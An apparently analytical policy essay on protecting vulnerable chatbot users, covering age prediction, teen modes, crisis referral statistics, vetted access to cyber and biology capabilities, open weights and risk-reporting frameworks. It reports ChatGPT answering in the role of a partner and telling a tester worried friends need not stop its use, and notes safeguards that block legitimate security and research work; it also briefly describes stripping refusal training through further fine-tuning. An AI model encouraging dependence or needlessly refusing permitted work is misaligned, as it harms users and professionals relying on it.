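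Thalidomide, which caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960, is back in use under similar restrictions. American doctors prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *Thalidomide—Then and Now* explains that women who could become pregnant must use two forms of contraception, complete a monthly survey and test negative for pregnancy. Brazil uses the drug for a complication of leprosy, and babies there have continued to be born with the defects. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that in two of three cases from 2005 and 2006, the doctor had prescribed the drug to someone other than the mother. Checks on the registered patient don't protect a relative who takes the tablets. AI products have the same problem when a teenager uses a parent's login, because the checks apply to the account holder.

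### Estimating users' ages

AI companies have no direct test for vulnerability, so they have to infer which users are vulnerable. Age is the easiest characteristic to estimate. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals it uses, such as the age of the account, when the user is active, and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 protections. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days and OpenAI never receives it.

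Neither of these pages gives an error rate. The only public figure seems to come from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would mistake about 12 million of them for adults if it had to judge them all, though it doesn't need to judge those who state their real age. OpenAI replied that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

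There is no public figure for how often adults are mistaken for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. An assessor needs both error rates, because a system that treated every user as a child would never mistake a minor for an adult but would be useless as a filter.

Outside testers got a worse result than the 12% figure suggests. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), they registered several accounts with an age of 19, then posed as young teenagers for seven days. In about 1,000 prompts, they mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A few accounts cannot establish an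 error rate. The system may also need more than a week of history, but it should not take that long to detect when a user has said they are 13.

### The teenage version and parental controls

ChatGPT for Teens runs on the same underlying model as the adult product, with different settings, instructions and automated checks. It limits graphic violence, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also reminds users to take breaks. Parents who link their account to their child's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive alerts.

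Some of this worked when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested it. ChatGPT refused explicit requests for sexual role-play, and clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound. But when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied that the tester didn't have to stop.

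Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours on ChatGPT but started new chats along the way saw none. The reminders would therefore miss many of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for hours at a time, whom they would presumably help most. Teenagers could also get around the blocked hours by changing the time zone on their device.

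Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees, since the teenager can refuse to link accounts or unlink them later. There are no public figures on how many families use ChatGPT's controls. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that such controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. The controls may also fail the teenagers most at risk. One character the testers invented was a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father, and an alert sent to the wrong parent could endanger her.

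### Crisis detection and referral

Age checks do not find vulnerable adults, so companies also look for signs of crisis in the conversation. They usually respond by giving the user a crisis line number. For a test of ChatGPT for Teens, three child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for some kind of referral. Testers ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version.

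| What the response contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Either of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. ChatGPT also referred users to crisis help in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that did not call for it. Teenagers who see a hotline number every time they mention trouble concentrating may stop noticing it.

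These percentages can't show that the teenage version made ChatGPT worse, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. A reply without a hotline also isn't always bad. Telling a 13-year-old to go to their mother may be more useful, and ChatGPT did so more often after the launch.

Parental alerts were slower than a crisis requires. On some accounts, no alert ever came. The Institute tested two other accounts over several weeks and received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first sign of crisis. The two after the launch came within an hour, but neither showed when the conversation had taken place. When the Institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

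Testing with single prompts may also make chatbots look safer than they are. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that several chatbots handled short exchanges about mental health well but did much worse in long ones, which are closer to how teenagers use them. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests took place before it had introduced important updates. Companies change these products so often that they can say this about almost any outside test, which is a reason to test them continually.

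All of these results describe what a chatbot writes. No company appears to have published how many users call the hotline, or how those users are doing a month later. iPLEDGE, despite its gaps, does try to count the pregnancies it fails to prevent. Cooper and colleagues note that critics consider a phone number inadequate, given how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide. They may be right, but without outcome data nobody knows how much a referral achieves.

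### Character.AI's ban and the companion-chatbot laws

Character.AI imposed a stronger restriction by ending open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18, though they could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company announced the change in October 2025, after families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers, and said it would take effect by 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day.

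The ban removed the feature at the centre of the lawsuits and left the rest of the product in place, much as the FDA refused flavoured e-cigarettes while allowing a tobacco-flavoured one. But it protects only users the company recognises as minors. There seem to be no public data on how many minors got around the ban, how many moved to another chatbot, or whether those who stopped were better off. Researchers could have learned a lot by following a few thousand of these teenagers before and after the ban.

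Some states now require safeguards by law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and say that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires crisis procedures and regular reminders for users of any age.

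*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists SB 243 among the laws that create a need for reliable age checks. But SB 243's extra protections apply to users the operator *knows* are minors, so a company that avoids finding out users' ages may have fewer duties.

SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The first reports are due in July 2027. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis, that detection has improved, or that the chatbot is referring more people who don't need it.

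### Adding a filter to the invented model

The invented model shows how accurate a filter has to be. Through research, the model gives 100 million people a total of 10,000 healthy life-years a year, but it also causes 100 deaths among 2 million vulnerable users, a loss of 5,000 healthy life-years. If a filter catches 80% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 10% of the other 98 million, the company restricts 11.4 million people, of whom 1.6 million are vulnerable and 9.8 million, or about six in seven, are not.

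This filter may be worth using even though it looks poor. If the people it catches are at average risk and restriction prevents all the harm to them, it prevents 80 deaths and saves 4,000 healthy life-years. Spread over 11.4 million people, that is 0.00035 years each, or about 3 hours. The restriction is therefore worthwhile unless it deprives restricted people of more than about 3 hours of healthy life a year on average.

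Separation can work here because restricted users still benefit from the research. A patient can take a drug that the model helped to discover without ever having used the model. The full gain of 10,000 years remains, while the loss from deaths falls from 5,000 years to 1,000. The net benefit therefore rises from 5,000 years to 9,000, minus any losses from the restriction itself. If people gained only through their own use of the model, the restricted users would lose 53 minutes each, or 1,140 years in total, which is still much less than the 4,000 years saved by preventing deaths.

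If the restriction itself has only minor drawbacks, the filter also settles the disagreement between the two panels. Both would release the model, because the 20 remaining deaths a year are well below either panel's limit. On the same assumption, the inequality aversion (ε) at which a regulator would refuse the model rises from about 1.2 to 3.3. But the filter misses 400,000 vulnerable users, who still face a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each year so that other people can gain 53 minutes. Anyone who thinks that such small gains can never justify a death will still object.

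The 3 hours refer to lost health, not to time without a chatbot. Most people could lose access for a weekend without harming their health, but some vulnerable users may depend on the chatbot. Suppose that a quarter of the people the filter catches, or 400,000 people, get relief from it equal to 1% of full health over the year. Without it, they would lose 4,000 healthy life-years in total, exactly as many as the restriction saves. A version that still talks with these users but responds more carefully is therefore likely to be better than a lockout, if it prevents most of the deaths.

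The table shows how the limit of 3 hours changes with the filter.

| Filter | Deaths prevented | People restricted | Highest acceptable cost per restricted person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 | 11.4 million | 3.1 hours |
| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 10% | 80 | 2.6 million | 13.6 hours |
| Restriction prevents only half the harm to those caught | 40 | 11.4 million | 1.5 hours |
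| Restricts everyone | 100 | 100 million | 26 minutes |

A company can usually catch more vulnerable users by making its filter more sensitive, but it then flags more of everyone else. Suppose that catching 90% of vulnerable users meant wrongly flagging 30% of the others. The change would prevent only 10 more deaths while restricting another 19.8 million people, so it would be worthwhile only if each of them lost less than about 13 minutes. Averaging over everyone restricted would put the limit at 1.3 hours, which is far too high for judging the change. Assessors should therefore judge each increase in sensitivity separately, as the FDA's reviewers did when they compared the 19-day wait with the 12 pregnancies it had caught.

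An assessor could not yet do this calculation for real chatbots, because the 12% error rate concerns age. Even an age check with no errors could be a bad filter for vulnerability, since most teenagers are not in crisis and many people in crisis are adults.

### Privacy and stigma

To estimate a user's age, a company has to analyse when and how that person uses the product, and adults mistaken for minors have to show their face or an identity document to correct the error. OpenAI has called this a "privacy compromise for adults" but considers it worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

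A filter for mental illness would be much more intrusive. It would produce a list of people who are probably depressed, psychotic or suicidal, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Users who knew about it might hide their symptoms, and the filter would then catch fewer of them. They might also worry about who else would find out. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* raised the possibility of involving the police in rare cases of acute distress among users under 18. Even the isotretinoin registry, which has a clear medical purpose, has trouble getting information from patients. In the latest period the FDA reviewed, it had no information about what had gone wrong in 95 of 184 pregnancies, in some cases because patients did not respond or declined to take part.

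Restricting people because of their mental health also risks treating them as less capable than other adults. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age. The 9.8 million people whom the hypothetical filter wrongly flags would have no obvious way to appeal, because no document proves that someone is not about to have a breakdown.

A company can avoid both problems by giving all users the safer behaviour, which requires no list and singles nobody out. The last row of the table covers this case, and its limit is a loss of 26 minutes of healthy life per person per year. Cutting off open-ended chat for every adult could well exceed that limit. But most users would lose almost nothing if replies about suicide were more careful, or if the company removed a feature that encourages people to keep talking late at night, so these changes should fall well within it. Filters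 make more sense for restrictions that would be a significant loss to the general public.

### Displacement to less safe products

Restricted users may evade the restrictions or go elsewhere. A teenager can register as an adult, switch to a competitor, or run an openly available model without safeguards. If a quarter of the vulnerable users caught by the hypothetical filter moved to a chatbot twice as dangerous, the filter would prevent only 40 deaths instead of 80. If half of them moved, it would prevent none, and the 9.8 million others would still lose access.

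Strict rules can also put people off a product that would have helped them. Isotretinoin prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began, and some of the people who went without presumably had severe acne and no intention of becoming pregnant.

Laws that apply to every company reduce displacement, because a teenager who leaves one chatbot finds the same protections on the next. They cannot control a model that someone runs on a home computer, but few teenagers in distress are likely to go to that trouble when a familiar app is available. A company that restricts its product could also tell users where else to find help and, with their consent, ask some of them later what they did instead. Their answers would help show whether the restriction had prevented harm or only moved it to another company's product.

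### Vulnerability that comes and goes

According to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, OpenAI moves the user's account to the adult version at that age, and extra safety settings become optional. A law or a company has to set an age cutoff somewhere, but a suicidal 17-year-old is no safer the day after turning 18. An adult who has used a chatbot happily for two years may also become suicidal within a week of losing a job.

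iPLEDGE deals with changes like this by testing patients every month. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to look for signs of crisis in every conversation, whatever the user's age or history. OpenAI's parental alerts seemed to do the reverse, since the Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that they depended on the account's history more than on how serious a message was. If so, a teenager who has only ever asked for help with algebra may get no alert the first time they mention suicide.

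A user's history still matters for other reasons, such as recognizing symptoms that recur. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it had been a joke and told ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory. If the tester had reported the symptoms again a week later, ChatGPT might have treated them as new. A company therefore has to balance the privacy of users who were joking against the safety of those who were not.

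Restrictions imposed because a user is in crisis should end when the crisis does. If the harm from a restriction is proportional to how long it lasts, one that takes away 20 hours of healthy life over a year takes away about 23 minutes over a week. For the invented model, the year-long restriction would fail the 3-hour test, but a week-long one would pass if it prevented as many deaths. However, a company can use such short restrictions only if it detects a crisis within minutes and can tell when it is over, and nobody has published evidence that any chatbot can do either reliably.

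## Reserving some capabilities for vetted users

To protect a suicidal teenager, a company first has to detect the crisis. Other harms depend on requests most people never make, such as asking for code to break into a company's servers or for help making a virus more dangerous. With vetted access, a company can block these requests from the public but allow them from users whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as security teams and biologists.

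Vetted access developed from two older practices. In a staged release, a developer gradually opens a model to more people and looks for problems as it does so. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, and took about nine months to publish the full version. In structured access, people use a model on the developer's servers and never get a copy, so the developer can set conditions, watch for abuse and shut out anyone who breaks the rules. It can also set different conditions for different people.

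### Programmes for security teams

AI companies have gone furthest with vetted access in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same skills. For example, skill at finding flaws helps security teams fix them and criminals exploit them.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Business applicants show a government identity document, give basic details of their company and explain what they want to do. The terms allow only authorised, defensive work and forbid members from sharing their access. OpenAI does not expect these checks to stop all misuse.

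OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access to a request for code that exploits a known flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or offers a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but will not use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group after stronger checks, also prepares the attack on the live system. OpenAI designed this version to refuse less, not to be much better at hacking. OpenAI also requires individuals who use the most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, since a stolen account would defeat the checks.

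OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls critical. In testing, Astra found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them. OpenAI therefore limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*), whom it declined to name (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to secure their systems. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk (OpenAI, 2026, *Safety overview*).

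In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The organisations included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The new members included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*).

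The figure of 10,000 flaws found does not show how many the partners fixed, or how many they would have found with older tools. OpenAI's count of more than 3,000 serious flaws fixed is closer to a measure of benefit, but it comes from Codex Security, a separate scanning tool, so it does not show what vetted access adds.

Anthropic now offers the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, and by default the company keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security professionals apply through a verification programme that has had three tiers since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to test it. Without verification, the public models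 would be of little use to security professionals, because the safeguards block most cyber work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges.

### Programmes for biologists

Many of Anthropic's safeguards are classifiers, automated checks meant to block dangerous requests. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus, and a classifier that checks only the question cannot tell them apart. Anthropic therefore exempts some trusted users. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these exemptions among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 rare disease research grants that they might be eligible for an exemption if their project was likely to trigger the biology classifiers. Life scientists can also apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a dedicated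 verification programme.

OpenAI asks more of organisations seeking access for biology research than it asks of security teams. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Its researchers can then use OpenAI's main models for approved work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. Eligible institutions can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI's *Request access* describes as the company's most capable model for life sciences research.

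Some biologists need a copy of the model itself, for instance to train it further on confidential data. For models with dangerous capabilities, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests controlled downloads, in which only approved users receive a copy. The developer cannot monitor what they do with it afterwards, so vetting them beforehand matters even more.

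Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many biologists have applied for access, how many it turned down, or whether any approved user has misused the access. An assessor would need to know at least whether approved users have misused it to judge whether the checks work.

### Misuse and ordinary conversation

Vetting is suited to preventing misuse because the people who would do harm are usually different from those who would do good. A criminal can lie on a form, but will find it harder to prove that a hospital employs them to test its network. About 40% of the incidents Li and colleagues examined involved malicious use, so vetting could in principle address a large category of harm, though it would miss offenders who use openly available tools.

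Reserving capabilities for vetted users does much less to protect vulnerable users. A chatbot can encourage a delusion through ordinary conversation, without any knowledge of hacking or virology, and a company cannot reserve ordinary conversation for professionals without taking the chatbot away from everyone else. OpenAI could keep Astra's hacking abilities from the public indefinitely, and the risk to a teenager in crisis would be the same. Vetting also does not identify vulnerable professionals, since a biologist may pass every check on employer and purpose and still be suicidal.

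An assessor should therefore be wary when a company cites its vetting programme as evidence that a model is safe in general. The assessor should count the programme in the table row for people who never use the model, such as victims of fraud and hacking, but not in the entry for people in crisis.

### How much research must pass through vetted users

A company could still protect vulnerable users by giving the whole model only to vetted researchers. For the invented model, suppose this prevents all 100 deaths, which saves 5,000 healthy life-years a year. It also loses any research that people outside the programme would have done with the model. If *s* is the share of the research gain that passes through vetted users, the regulator compares:

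vetted-only release = 10,000 × *s*

unrestricted release = 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000

If we count only the research benefit, vetted-only release is better when *s* is more than half. If *s* is 70%, vetted-only release produces 7,000 healthy life-years each year, compared with 5,000 for unrestricted release.

The share of the benefit that comes through vetted users is likely to vary by field. New drugs need laboratories and clinical trials, so most of the gain would probably pass through institutions that a company can verify. Mathematics needs less equipment, so a student or an amateur with a good idea might produce an important proof. The regulator should count only research that would be lost, since some people who fail the vetting would get the same result with another tool.

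Regulators who give deaths more weight would prefer vetted-only release at a smaller share. The second invented panel would prefer it if *s* were above 40%. The first would prefer it at any share, because it prefers no release to unrestricted release. Anyone who thinks that gains of 53 minutes can never justify a death would also prefer it at any share, since it provides some of the gains without the deaths.

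But the public may also benefit from using the model directly, for example through relief from depression or help with understanding a diagnosis. Vetted-only release loses nearly all of this. If these direct benefits add up to *B* healthy life-years a year, vetted-only release is better only when:

*s* > 0.5 + *B*/10,000

| Direct benefit per person each year | Total for 100 million people | Share of research that must pass through vetted users |
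|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | More than 50% |
| 10 minutes of healthy life | 1,900 healthy life-years | More than 69% |
| 20 minutes | 3,800 | More than 88% |
| 30 minutes | 5,700 | Impossible, because it would exceed 100% |

Unrestricted release has a higher total than vetted-only release if people gain even a small direct benefit, more than about 26 minutes, from their own use of the model. This holds even when vetted users do all the research.

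A company also has better options than vetting users for reducing harm from conversation. The imperfect filter for vulnerable users left a net benefit of 9,000 healthy life-years, minus any losses from the restriction. If those losses are small, release to vetted users alone does more good than the filter only if they do more than 90% of the research. The required share is even higher when the public's direct benefits are included.

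Vetting compares much better if the 100 deaths come from misuse, such as attackers using the model to shut down hospital computers. The company can then withhold only the hacking capability from the public. People keep their direct benefits either way, so those benefits, however large, cancel out and the required share returns to 50%. Research that doesn't need the hacking capability can also continue, and it counts towards the share.

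Anthropic has a public model, Fable 5.2, and a counterpart for vetted users, Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The small gap suggests that a company can reserve dangerous capabilities without hindering science much in general, though a virologist whose whole project falls in a blocked area would lose far more.

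Two problems again raise the share of the research gain that vetted users must account for. If safeguards interrupt harmless work, as OpenAI warned Astra's might, the public loses part of its benefit. And if attackers steal or borrow approved accounts, some of the harm continues. If a tenth of the deaths still occurred, the share would have to exceed 55%.

### People left out of the programmes

Companies that run these programmes gain power over other businesses. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI's terms let it suspend a member's access at its sole discretion and without a refund, so a firm that has built its service around the model could lose its customers.

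Small institutions and independent researchers may have trouble qualifying. OpenAI expects applicants to its biology programme to have controls such as periodic access reviews and separation of duties, which a university can arrange more easily than a two-person laboratory. A biologist who works alone cannot show that the research matches an institution's mission. Cost matters less for cybersecurity, but Anthropic does not offer its verification programme on the free plan.

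Researchers in poorer countries also start at a disadvantage. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In June, Anthropic added organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but that could still leave out most of the world.

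Governments can narrow access further. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said that such government approval should not become the long-term default. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic had taken two models offline earlier that month to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. When the government later lifted its controls on one of the models, Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations.

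*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of the other model, Fable 5, and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. If he is right, the directive took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still get an equivalent one, so it may have reduced safety.

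OpenAI responds to the charge of gatekeeping by saying that it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It says it relies on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and plans to automate them over time. This is a fair answer for an individual professional who has a passport and an employer, but it is less convincing for the highest levels of access, such as that given to the unnamed group that tested Astra, because outsiders cannot see what the criteria were.

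A stronger reply is that people can benefit from a capability they are not allowed to use. When a vetted team repairs widely used software, the repair protects any clinic, in any country, that installs the update. In June 2026 OpenAI began letting vetted security firms use its models in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help maintain free, publicly available software, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Public health teams and researchers can apply for free use of GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

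These measures work well where many people share the same software or need the same medicine. They do less for a hospital that runs software nobody else uses, or for patients with a disease that no vetted laboratory studies. A regulator could require companies to publish acceptance rates by country and size of institution, give reasons for refusals, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Users would still need approval, but the public could see which kinds of applicants are refused.

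### Why open weights end the separation

All these programmes require the developer to keep control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explain that the developer then cannot choose who uses the model or take copies back. It also cannot close an account, apply an age check or alert a parent. A business that runs the model for its own customers can add such protections, but users can go elsewhere or run the model themselves.

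Before publishing a model, a developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo this. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hide it. Researchers have broken some of the best methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most people lack the skills to do this, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for anyone to download.

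Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. But this withholds the capability from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, unless the developer trains a second model for the researchers. Some scientists are trying to confine selected capabilities to separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the public download and reserve for vetted users. So far the technique has worked only at small scale.

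Publishing a model's weights addresses many complaints about gatekeepers. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep patients' data there. Researchers can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect, check the developer's claims, and study the model's inner workings in ways that remote access does not allow. Security teams can use it without anyone's permission. Tse and colleagues also expect open weights to increase competition and give more countries a say in how AI develops. Z.AI has an interest in these arguments because it publishes open-weight models. But both Z.AI and Concordia AI accept that these benefits do not settle whether a developer should publish any particular model.

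They sort models into three zones for that decision. The developer publishes a green-zone model in full, restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspends the release of a red-zone model. Since nobody can control access to a published model, they recommend stricter limits for it than for one on a company's servers. They also tell developers to judge a model by the risk it adds beyond what people can already get. They give no numerical formula for combining these considerations, so two developers could place the same model in different zones.

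Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Vetted users then no longer had access that others lacked, but the earlier stages may have given defenders time to prepare. OpenAI considers it unlikely that advanced hacking capabilities will stay with a few American companies for long, so vetted access to a closed model may also provide only a head start.

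Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can no longer withdraw the model. Suppose the regulator thinks the invented model is equally likely to cause 20 deaths a year or 300. With 20 deaths, the net gain is 9,000 healthy life-years a year, and with 300 there is a net loss of 5,000, so the average is a gain of 2,000. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the regulator can withdraw it when a study finds that the true number is 300, which raises the average gain to 4,500 a year after the study. With published weights, the average stays at 2,000. To make up the difference, open weights would have to add another 2,500 healthy life-years a year through extra research or access for people whom gatekeepers exclude.

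## Making, recording and revising the decision

The developer of a general-purpose model usually decides whether to release it. At Anthropic, staff write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, then receive the report. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. Other developers mostly promise to keep certain risks below a limit.

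### Capping risk or weighing it against benefit

These two rules can lead to opposite decisions. The invented model adds 10,000 healthy life-years a year and takes away 5,000, so a regulator who weighs benefits against harms would release it. A regulator who lets no product add more than a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death would refuse it, because it exposes its vulnerable users to five times that risk. The second regulator would still refuse it if the research gain were ten times as large, while the first would accept that larger gain even if it came with almost 2,000 deaths a year.

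A limit on each person's risk protects vulnerable users only if the regulator applies it to them separately. Averaged over all 100 million users, the model's 100 deaths are a risk of one in a million, well under the limit. The filter for vulnerable users cuts total deaths but not the risk to each vulnerable user it misses. A regulator could therefore accept the filtered model under a limit on total deaths and refuse it under a limit on each person's risk.

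Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the two rules for industrial hazards. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treated an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The risk to the invented model's vulnerable users falls in this middle range. By that standard, the company could release the model, but it would have to add the filter unless the filter's cost far exceeded the value of the lives it saved.

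A cap is attractive mainly because nobody has to estimate the benefits, and a company can commit to it before it knows how profitable a model will be. But a cap on the deaths a chatbot causes can increase total deaths if it keeps off the market a chatbot that prevents more deaths than it causes. A limit on the net change in risk would avoid this, but the regulator would need evidence about prevented deaths.

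Anthropic's experience shows another weakness. From 2023 its policy worked like a cap, because a model that reached a given capability had to have matching safeguards. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, explaining that it often could not tell whether a model had reached the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, and argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

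These are serious reasons, but Anthropic still loosened its cap before the strictest part ever applied. The company changed two of its risk thresholds again before its August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because otherwise they will find reasons to make exceptions whenever they are in a hurry to release something. A regulator could make a cap more stable, because the company could not rewrite it.

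### How Anthropic counts benefits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, covers four kinds of catastrophe, including sabotage by AI systems and the development of biological weapons. Anthropic rated three of the risks very low and the fourth low but substantially uncertain. It concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the forefront of AI puts it in a position to do good.

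The evidence for the benefits is a list of examples. Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, shares its safety methods, and supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. The example closest to a measurement is that more than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors, which link its models to scientific literature and similar sources, over 28 days. This is a count of use, with the same weakness as OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT, and Anthropic did not estimate what the scientists discovered or who gained from it. None of the examples is broken down by group, so they don't show whether the people at risk share in the benefits.

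Anthropic uses the right comparison in one respect, because it tries to count only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. It also acknowledges that the benefits section will matter more if the risks rise. If the risks really are very low, even a rough account of the benefits may be enough.

The larger problem is that the policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic studies suicide, self-harm and users' delusions in other research, and assesses child safety separately. It can therefore count better education and healthcare as benefits in its risk reports without counting a teenager's death as a harm. For the invented model, an assessor who followed this approach would count the 10,000 healthy life-years but not the 100 deaths.

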